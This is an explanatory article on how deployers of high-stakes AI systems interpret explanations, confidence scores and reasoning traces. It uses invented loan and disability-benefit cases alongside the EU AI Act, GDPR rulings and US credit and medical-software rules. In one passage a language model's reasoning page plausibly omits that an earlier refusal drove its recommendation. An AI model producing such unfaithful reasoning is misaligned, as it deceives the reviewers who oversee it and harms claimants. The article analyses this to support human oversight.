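# Transparency of AI outputs for deployers: explanations, confidence scores and reasoning traces in high-stakes decisions

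## What a deployer receives with an AI output, and the terms needed to judge it

Transparency of AI outputs means giving the people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system enough information to interpret its outputs, judge how far to rely on them and recognise when to set them aside. It matters most where organisations use AI to help make decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan or a public agency approves a benefit claim. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires it for many such systems. The information is usually an explanation of the output, a confidence score (a number or label meant to express how likely the output is to be right) or, with language models, a reasoning trace (the text the model writes before its final answer).

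### Two invented cases

Both of these cases are invented, along with every figure in them.

A bank uses a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default within twelve months. The model works on tabular data, meaning a row of values for each applicant, such as income, existing debts, missed payments in the past two years and years in the current job. For one applicant it returns 18 percent. The bank sends every application above 15 percent to a loan officer, who can approve or refuse it.

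A public agency uses a language model to recommend whether to grant disability-benefit claims. The model receives the whole case file. One sixty-page file contains the claimant's form, a physiotherapist's assessment, a hospital consultant's letter, and a cover sheet recording that the agency refused an earlier claim. A claimant qualifies under the agency's rules if they cannot walk more than 50 metres without stopping. The physiotherapist measured 200 metres in March. The consultant wrote in September that the condition had worsened and that the claimant now stops after about 40 metres. The model recommends refusing the claim.

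What the loan officer or the caseworker sees on the screen depends on what the system's maker chose to deliver:

| | Bank: loan application | Agency: benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bare output | Default risk 18% | Refuse |
| List of factors | Average applicant 10%; missed payments +6 points; debt relative to income +4; years in current job −2 | Passages with most weight: the March assessment; the claimant's own answer about walking |
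| Confidence score | "Confidence: high" | "Confidence: 85%" |
| Page of reasoning | None from this model, though a separate language model could turn the list of factors into a paragraph | A page that states the 50-metre rule, cites the 200 metres measured in March and concludes that the claimant does not qualify |

The bare output gives a loan officer almost nothing to dispute. The list of factors is more useful. If the applicant can prove that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake, the officer knows that the score rests partly on bad data. "Confidence: high" is harder to interpret, because the 18 percent is already a probability and it is unclear what the confidence refers to. The page of reasoning reads like a colleague's note and appears to be the most informative. A caseworker who compares it with the file will notice that it omits the September letter, but can't tell from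 the page whether the earlier refusal on the cover sheet influenced the recommendation.

Agencies already use AI on benefit claims. In a dispute over such tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had complained that claims-processing technology produced incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

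### How the outputs come about

Suppose the bank used written rules instead of a model, and one rule was to refuse anyone with more than two missed payments in a year. Anyone could read the rule to learn why the software refused an applicant, so a separate explanation would hardly be needed. The AI Act does not cover such software, because its introductory notes, in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, exclude systems that only execute rules defined solely by people.

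To build a trained model, the bank's supplier collects many thousands of past loans, each with its outcome, instead of writing the rules by hand. It then runs a training procedure that starts from a rough guess and adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever its predictions are wrong. In a neural network, the type of model behind today's language models, these numbers are called weights, and they set the strength of the connections between small processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, since the model learns its patterns from data and uses features that no one coded by hand. Some trained models are small enough for a person to read in full, but large language models are far too big for that. Their strategies are encoded in the billions of computations they perform for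 every word, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far, which at the agency includes the instructions and the sixty pages, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After the words "the claimant can walk 200", the model may assign nearly all the probability to "metres". After "Recommendation:", it might assign 70 percent to "refuse" and 30 percent to "grant". If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, about three runs in ten on the same file will produce "grant". If it always picks the most likely token, the output will be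 much more stable, even though the probabilities are the same.

The model generates the page of reasoning by this same process, one token at a time. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the reasoning can influence the recommendation only if the model writes the reasoning first.

The reviewer also deals with a whole system, and the model is one component of it. Bengio and colleagues, for example, call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The agency's system would include a component that turns scanned letters into text. If that component failed on the consultant's letter, the model never received the September evidence, and no explanation of the model's behaviour would reveal the failure.

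### Four roles

Four roles matter here, and the AI Act defines the first two (European Commission, *Article 3*). The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the bank and the agency. A bank that builds a loan model for its own use is both provider and deployer, because the Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service. The *reviewer* is the person at the deployer who reads an output and decides what to do with it. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, here the loan applicant or the claimant.

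The agency and the caseworker need different information because they face different choices. The agency, as deployer, has to decide whether to use the system, for which claims, and with how much checking. It therefore needs to know how the system performs on claims like its own, and even a perfect account of one claimant's file would be of little help. The caseworker, who has made none of those choices and has perhaps twenty minutes for the file, needs to know which parts of the recommendation to double-check.

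Claimants usually see only a letter with the decision, not the output itself. They need to know whether the agency had the facts right, which facts counted, and what evidence might change the result. They also know things nobody else in the chain does, such as how far the walk to the shop really is, but they can correct an error only if the letter is specific enough to reveal it. The provider knows how it trained and tested the system but may never see a real claim, so it depends on deployers to report what goes wrong.

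A single text will rarely serve every reader. A list of forty numerical factors may help a bank specialist check the model for defects, but most applicants would learn nothing from it.

### Information about the system and information about one output

Some of what a deployer receives describes the system as a whole. The most important item is the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes them in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Another is the system's tested accuracy. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an accuracy figure from a different use is weak evidence of performance.

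Suppose the agency's provider ran the system on 2,000 old claims, had senior caseworkers decide the same claims afresh, and found that the system's recommendations matched their decisions 90 percent of the time. The agency can use this figure to plan staffing and checks. A caseworker can infer from it that about one recommendation in ten is likely to be wrong, but not whether the one on the screen is. To judge that, the caseworker needs information about the individual output, such as the factors behind it, a confidence score specific to that claim, or the passages it rests on.

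Reviewers still need the system-level information. If all 2,000 test claims concerned physical conditions and today's claim is psychiatric, the 90 percent does not apply to it, and neither, probably, does any confidence score that the provider checked on the same claims. The reviewer can notice this only by knowing what the system was for. They could not detect it from the model's reasoning about the claim, because the model will write a fluent page of reasoning for any file it receives.

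*Explaining decisions made with AI* makes a related distinction. It is guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and national institute for data science (The Alan Turing Institute) on explaining decisions to the people they affect. According to Out-Law News, it separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs a system's design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision. The ICO has had the guidance under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

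### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a single output can be good in two different ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on systems that process language, calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

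In the benefit case, the page of reasoning cites a real document, applies the agency's real rule and reaches the recommendation without a gap. Suppose an engineer deletes only the cover sheet and runs the file again with the software set to take the most likely token each time, and the recommendation changes to "grant". The earlier refusal on the cover sheet was evidently affecting the output, but the page doesn't mention it. The reasoning was plausible but not faithful, and the caseworker could not have discovered this by rereading it. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that reasoning text can lay out a valid path to the answer that is not the computation the model performed.

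A faithful but implausible explanation looks worse than a plausible but unfaithful one, but it may be more valuable. Suppose the bank's list of factors shows three extra points of risk because the applicant applied after midnight. A loan officer will find this absurd, but if the list is faithful, the model did use the application time, and the bank badly needs to know that. A provider that refines its explanations until users find them sensible could easily remove this item first. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. It defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct, so a convincing explanation is not evidence of a correct output either.

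Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since legal consequences depend on it. The judge would be better off with no explanation and aware of not knowing how the model reasoned.

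Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not have needed the explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly, as the engineer did by deleting the cover sheet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can yield different conclusions for different tasks and models. Any explanation short enough to read also leaves out part of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree, which lets people judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

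### Appropriate reliance and trust

A faithful explanation benefits the claimant only if it leads the caseworker to a better decision. Asking caseworkers whether they trust the system is the wrong way to measure this because, as Lee and See explain in *Trust in automation*, trust is an attitude that only partly determines reliance, which is a behaviour. A caseworker who thinks poorly of the model may accept every recommendation because thirty files are due by Friday, while one who thinks highly of it may still work through each file alone, out of habit or because the tool takes too long to open. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), therefore warn that researchers can be misled when they use a trust questionnaire to predict what people will do, or use behaviour to infer what people think.

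The aim is *appropriate reliance*, so counting how often reviewers follow the system is not enough either. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) names the two ways of missing this aim as over-reliance (accepting an incorrect output) and under-reliance (rejecting a correct one).

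A numerical example shows how much this definition adds. The agency's system makes 100 recommendations, each to grant or refuse a claim, and 90 are right. Three caseworkers each decide the same 100 claims, and a caseworker who rejects a recommendation makes the opposite decision.

- Caseworker A accepts all 100 and gets 90 decisions right.
- Caseworker B rejects 12, of which 8 were wrong and 4 were right, and gets 94 decisions right.
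- Caseworker C also rejects 12, of which 1 was wrong and 11 were right, and gets 80 decisions right.

B and C both follow the system in 88 claims out of 100, so the agency could not tell them apart by that figure. Only B improved on the system. A does better than C without exercising any judgement, which is why Raees and Papangelis do not accept good results from a highly accurate system as proof of appropriate reliance. A also passes all ten of the system's errors on to the claimants.

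The definition assumes that someone can establish which outputs were right. Experienced staff at the agency can do this by applying the rules to the complete file, though it is laborious. It is harder at the bank, because one applicant's repayment or default can't show whether an estimate of 18 percent was right. The bank can only check the estimate across many applicants with similar scores, of whom about 18 in 100 should default if the estimate is right. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

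An explanation can also help users judge when to rely on a system without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon learn to reject outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its output. A bank could use such highlighting to catch errors, but not to tell an applicant why a loan was refused.

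## Reading the legal requirement

The AI Act's strictest transparency rules apply only to *high-risk AI systems*, which are systems in categories the Act lists. The systems in both invented cases qualify, because Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The four articles that matter most to the bank and the agency are Article 13, on what the provider must give the deployer; Article 14, on what reviewers must be able to do; Article 26, on the deployer's duties; and Article 86, on what an affected person can ask for.

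### What the provider must supply

The first paragraph of Article 13, in the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to make the operation of the system itself "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The type and degree of transparency must be "appropriate", judged by whether the provider and deployer can meet their obligations under Section 3 of the same chapter, which includes Article 26.

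The second paragraph requires instructions for use that deployers can understand. The Act defines these as the provider's information about the system's intended purpose and proper use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). They therefore describe the system as a whole and don't include the list of factors behind one applicant's 18 percent. If the Act requires such a list at all, the requirement must come from the first paragraph or from Article 14.

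The third paragraph sets out the minimum contents of the instructions, and several items carry a qualifier:

| Item in the instructions | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | None |
| Intended purpose | None |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | None |
| Circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
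| The system's technical ability to supply information that helps explain its output | "where applicable" |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" |
| Specifications for input data, and relevant facts about training and test data | "when appropriate" |
| Information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it properly | "where applicable" |
| Changes that the provider planned in advance | "if any" |
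| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | None |
| How to collect, store and interpret the system's logs | "where relevant" |

The agency will always receive an overall accuracy figure, but it will receive a separate figure for psychiatric claims only "when appropriate". In practice the provider first decides whether a separate figure is appropriate, and an authority may disagree later. An agency that needs the separate figure would do better to require it in the purchase contract.

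The qualifier on interpretation is the strangest. Every high-risk system must allow deployers to interpret its output, but the instructions have to help them do so only "where applicable". Perhaps the drafters were thinking of outputs that need no explanation, such as "Page 2 of the form is missing". A loan officer who sees "18%", however, needs to be told that it is the probability of default within twelve months.

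### Whether Article 13 requires an explainable model

Some readers of Article 13 think it requires providers of high-risk systems to use models whose workings people can understand. Others think it only requires providers to supply enough information for the systems to be used properly.

The demanding view has some support in the text. The duty to design a transparent system is separate from the duty to write instructions, and it would add little if a good manual were always enough. The design duty also isn't qualified by "where applicable". AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, comes close to this view in its guide to Article 13. The guide defines transparency as a quality of systems that are "fully interpretable and understandable" to everyone who creates or interacts with them. Taken literally, this definition would exclude today's large language models, which even their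 developers don't fully understand.

The wording better supports the modest view. The first paragraph requires "sufficiently" transparent operation and an "appropriate" degree of transparency, and both words allow for differences between systems. Article 13 mentions explaining an output only once, in the item on the system's technical ability to supply such information. That item includes the words "where applicable", which imply that some lawful high-risk systems lack this ability. Finally, deployers must be able to interpret the system's output, not the model itself. A loan officer who knows that about 18 in 100 applicants with a given score default within twelve months has interpreted the score without knowing how the model computed it.

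In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) concluded that the draft Act neither required explainable-AI techniques nor banned opaque models. Co-author Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer, had led the drafting of the Commission's proposal. That proposal did not contain the two items on explaining and interpreting outputs, which legislators later added with the words "where applicable".

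Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transparency". *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by the German technology association VDE, defines transparency as the level of access to the algorithm and data, a definition taken from an international technical report on software testing. That technical report defines explainability as the level of understanding of how a system reached a given result, and VDE says explainability supports transparency. Access to the algorithm would be useless to a loan officer. Under the Act, transparency depends on what the deployer can do with the output.

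On balance, the wording does not require providers to use explainable models. But documentation is not always enough, because deployers must be able to interpret and properly use the output of every high-risk system. Suppose the agency's system returned only "Refuse", with a flawless manual reporting 90 percent accuracy. The caseworker would not see that the September letter had no effect on the recommendation, and an authority could reasonably find the system too opaque for this use. A system that only flags missing documents might meet the requirement with one page of instructions.

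### What reviewers must be able to do

Article 14, which AESIA reproduces in a second guide, requires human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

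The duty on automation bias is weak as worded, because a caseworker could attend a training session on it, describe the bias perfectly and still accept every recommendation. AESIA therefore proposes a "forced error mode" that tests how readily users trust the system. The agency could mix deliberately wrong recommendations into a caseworker's files and count how many the caseworker rejects. It would have to intercept these files before any decision reached a claimant.

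AESIA also connects the right to override an output with the information reviewers receive, since nobody can supervise a system without understanding how it works. To help people interpret outputs, it recommends giving general information before specifics, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the output.

The guide illustrates this with an invented system that grants aid to families. Staff learn how accurately the system predicts social exclusion, whether it treats similar families alike, and what it predicted in each case. Technicians receive the same information in technical terms. Families receive an explanation in ordinary language of why their application was refused and under what conditions it would succeed.

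AESIA's guides are useful as a supervisor's view of good practice, but they are not binding, and a provider who follows them has no guarantee of compliance. They came out of a sandbox, a controlled environment for testing systems before they go on the market, in which AESIA and other Spanish authorities worked with twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies.

### What the deployer must do itself

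Under Article 26, the agency must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system, report certain risks and incidents, keep logs, and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their cases.

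These duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions exclude psychiatric claims, an agency that uses the system on such claims breaches Article 26. If the instructions do not mention psychiatric claims, the agency may use the system on them in good faith and learn of the problem only from appeals. The word "support" also matters to the caseworker with twenty minutes for a sixty-page file, because formal authority to override a recommendation is of little use without time to find a reason for doing so.

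### What the affected person can ask for

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter from a training course on AI and data protection, this right is narrower than the equivalent right in data protection law, because the deployer does not have to explain the logic behind the decision.

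Even the narrow right could help the claimant. A decision letter might state that an AI system recommended refusal, that a caseworker agreed, and that the decision was based on the 200 metres measured in March. The claimant could then point to the consultant's letter from September. But the decision letter would not reveal that the earlier refusal on the cover sheet had influenced the system, and the agency itself might not know this.

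Article 13 requires enough transparency to meet the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, but the duty to explain decisions comes from Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. An agency that owes a claimant an explanation therefore cannot easily argue that Article 13 obliges the provider to supply the material for it, so this is another point to settle in the contract.

The broader right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which already applies. People subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, though most academics, including the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, and most data protection authorities thought it did.

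This rule can apply even when a human signs off on the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to enter a contract. If the bank bought its 18 percent figure from a credit agency and its loan officers nearly always followed it, the applicant could probably demand an explanation from the agency.

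In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court set out what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a form of counterfactual. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

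The words "actually applied" suggest that a convincing account of the decision is not enough if the system worked differently, so the judgment comes closer than Article 86 to requiring a faithful explanation.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including both invented cases, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards became available, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates.

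According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also from a law firm, an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. The bank could therefore use an unchanged loan model for years without the provider having to meet Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the agency's, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged.

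Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. Cuatrecasas describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is outside them. On that description, Article 86 has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone Section 1, which contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, so there is nothing for Article 86 to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Neither law firm's summary addresses the point, so a cautious deployer would prepare to answer requests now.

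### Standards and official guidance

Providers will eventually be able to rely on harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. According to Orrick, delays to the standards helped cause the postponement. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 and gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

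Two of the drafts concern interpretation and oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both as under development in July:

- prEN 18229-2 covers transparency. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* promises terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. VDE still called it a draft on 3 November 2026.
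- prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, shows a public enquiry that ran until 7 October 2026, which makes publication by the end of the year look unlikely.

The DIN table of contents for the oversight draft follows Article 14 closely but is more specific. It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so the final standard may require evidence where the Act requires only awareness. Other clauses cover support for interpreting outputs, training material for the people who oversee a system, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Another covers "overload and conflict", which sounds relevant to caseworkers with many files and tight deadlines.

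The Commission's draft transparency guidelines of May 2026 concern Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine (ECIJA, *European Commission publishes draft Guidelines on Article 50 IA Transparency Obligations*, 2026). They do not interpret Article 13.

### Two American tests

US law has no general equivalent of Article 13, but two narrower rules specify more precisely what a person must be able to understand.

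Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that does not meet all the conditions is still lawful, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

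The FDA revised its guidance on this rule in January 2026. The revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but the condition on independent review remains because it comes from the statute. Under that condition, clinicians must be able to assess the grounds for an output, not just interpret it. Those grounds need not be a faithful account of the model's computation. A doctor can check a recommendation against the patient's results and a published guideline without knowing what happened inside the model.

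The credit rule protects applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The hypothetical bank could write "missed payments in the past two years" without mentioning the six points, but only if missed payments lowered the applicant's chances.

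The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse, and in 2023 that a lender cannot pick reasons from a sample form if they are not the real ones. The CFPB can easily withdraw circulars, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before citing it. The duty itself comes from the statute and Regulation B. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal to change Regulation B concerned other matters, such as indirect discrimination.

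The rules differ most in whose understanding counts:

| Rule | Who must be able to understand | What they must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | The output, well enough to interpret it and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewer | The system's capacities and limits, the output, and when to override it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer and the staff it assigns to oversight | The instructions for use, well enough to follow them and monitor the system |
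| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Affected person | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| US medical software rule | Health professional | The basis for a recommendation, well enough to review it independently |
| US credit rule | Refused applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |

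## Working out what a deployer must be able to do with an output

The AI Act requires transparency that is "sufficient" and "appropriate", but neither word is specific enough to test a system against. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) lists "appropriate" among the vague terms to avoid in explainability requirements. Its guideline, based on earlier research, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners, calls for measurable criteria. A complete requirement also states who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result.

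Suppose the agency's contract reads, "The system shall explain its recommendations appropriately." A testable version would be, "When a caseworker opens a recommendation to refuse, the system displays every passage in the file that states a walking distance, with its date. It misses none in 50 test files." A system that leaves out the consultant's September letter fails this requirement.

A carefully worded requirement may still not be worth having. Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of their guideline, although practitioners ranked it highly, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement meets a real need. The agency could write a testable requirement for a coloured diagram that no caseworker would use, so it should start from what the caseworker has to do.

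### From acts to pass marks

The deployer can work through five steps:

1. Name the reader, the situation and the thing to be explained. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) makes all three part of its basic requirement. At the agency, they are a caseworker, twenty minutes with a sixty-page file, and a recommendation to refuse.
2. List the acts open to the reader. A reviewer can usually accept the output, override it, ask for more evidence, escalate the case, or give the affected person reasons. If caseworkers have nobody to escalate to, the agency must fix that first.
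3. For each act, write down the question that the reviewer must answer before taking it.
4. Name the information that answers the question.
5. Set a pass mark, with test cases and a minimum score.

Asking reviewers what they would like to see can mislead a deployer at step 4, because people can want too much explanation or too little. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes to an explanation because its drawbacks don't occur to them. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's risk predictions. They tended to avoid explanations that might confront them with discrimination. According to a summary from Harvard, people also undervalued explanations when fairness was not at stake, because they did not foresee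 how an explanation would combine with what they already knew. For example, if an AI rates a loan as risky because of a two-year gap in employment, the explanation is most useful to an officer who knows the reason for the gap.

Asking for evidence and escalating are easy to confuse. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a content-moderation system in which the language model can answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy is unclear. Cases with poor evidence go to senior reviewers, and unclear policies lead to new guidelines. The agency can also ask the claimant for the missing document, an option moderators often lack. But no document will settle whether leaning on a wall for a moment counts as stopping, so a caseworker with that question should escalate it.

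The table below applies the steps to both invented cases. The pass marks are also invented. A real deployer would set them according to the harm a failure could cause.

| Act | Question | Information | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: accept | Do applicants with this score default as often as it predicts? | Default rates among past borrowers with similar scores | Predicted and actual rates differ by at most 2 points across 2,000 such loans |
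| Bank: override | Does the score rest on a wrong fact? | The values the model used and the factors that moved the score most | Officers find at least 40 of 50 planted data errors |
| Bank: ask for evidence | Could a missing document bring the risk below 15%? | Blank or estimated fields, and how far each could move the score | Officers request the right document in 45 of 50 test files |
| Bank: escalate | Is the applicant outside the system's intended purpose? | The intended purpose and a description of the test data | Officers escalate 19 of 20 applications of an excluded type |
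| Bank: give reasons | Which factors actually lowered the applicant's chances? | A faithful list of factors in ordinary words | In 95 of 100 refusals, improving each stated factor lowers the predicted risk |
| Agency: accept | Does the whole file support the recommendation? | Every passage on walking distance, with its date | The display misses no such passage in 50 test files |
| Agency: override | What evidence contradicts the recommendation? | Evidence that the recommendation left out | Given 20 wrong and 80 right recommendations, caseworkers reject at least 16 of the wrong ones and at most 4 of the right ones |
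| Agency: ask for evidence | Is a document missing or unreadable? | A list of expected documents and failed scans | The system gives a warning in all 20 files with an unreadable letter |
| Agency: escalate | Is the rule unclear, or the claim of an untested type? | The rule, its official guidance and the limits stated in the instructions for use | Caseworkers escalate 19 of 20 psychiatric claims |
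| Agency: give reasons | Which rule and facts decided the claim? | The rule, the caseworker's findings and the answer to any contrary evidence | A second caseworker can confirm every stated fact in 50 letters |

An explanation that helps with one of these acts may be useless for another. In the benefit case, the caseworker needs the September letter to detect the error, but the model's page of reasoning omits it. To explain a refusal, the agency needs the 50-metre rule and the facts it relied on. Neither will help if the claimant then complains that the earlier refusal biased the system's output. To answer that complaint, the agency would need the stored file, the exact model version, the result of rerunning the file without the cover sheet, and a record of what the caseworker did.

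Similarly, the bank can use its list of factors both to inform the loan officer and to write the refusal letter. If the applicant complains of discrimination, the bank also has to compare how the model treats different groups, which one applicant's factors can't show.

### What an indicator is worth

Every item in the table takes money to produce and time to read. One way to choose between them is by their *value of information*, a measure from decision theory. This value is the expected result of the best decisions someone could make with a piece of information, minus the expected result of the best decisions they could make without it. Information that could never change a decision has a value of zero.

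*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without it means a loss of 100, and carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 50. Taking the umbrella is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast that raises the chance from 60 to 80 percent does not change the decision, while one that lowers it from 40 to 20 percent makes leaving the umbrella at home the better choice and reduces the expected loss by 20. The paper also discounts information that a person's decisions already reflect. A loan officer who has just read the payslip gains nothing from seeing on the screen that income is low.

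In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply the measure to explanations. They prove that an explanation computed from the model's inputs and output can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains no new information. Its value to real people comes from their limited ability to use the information they already have. For example, a caseworker with twenty minutes may miss the September letter, which one with unlimited time and attention would find unaided.

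The paper therefore separates three quantities. The first is how much decisions could improve if someone made perfect use of the case information. The second is how much of that improvement people miss when they decide unaided. The third is how much their decisions actually improve when they see the explanation. A deployer can estimate the first two from old cases before it pays for an explanation feature. If caseworkers already catch nearly everything in the file, the feature can add little.

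Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, argue that reviewers often need the evidence a recommendation left out more than they need a restatement of the model's reasoning. They trained a language model to find such evidence in text, rewarding it only for findings that could make the decision better than the recommendation alone allowed. In one test, they constructed recommendations about heart problems that ignored two findings in the radiology reports, and the trained model recovered the missing information. For the benefit claim, a line such as "September letter: stops after about 40 metres" would help the reviewer more than the whole page of reasoning.

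The same approach helps to diagnose poor reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier paper from this group, distinguishes the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. Caseworker C, in the earlier example, rejected about the right number of recommendations but chose the wrong ones, so telling C to trust the system either more or less would not solve the problem.

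### A worked example

The agency's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A review costs 1 and an uncorrected error costs 20. Reviewers correct 75 percent of the errors they review and never make a correct recommendation wrong. The provider offers a flag that marks 250 of the recommendations as more likely to be wrong.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total |
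|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 25 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Review 250; the flag catches 80 errors | 250 | 40 | 800 | 1,050 |
| Review 250; the flag catches 25, as expected by chance | 250 | 81.25 | 1,625 | 1,875 |

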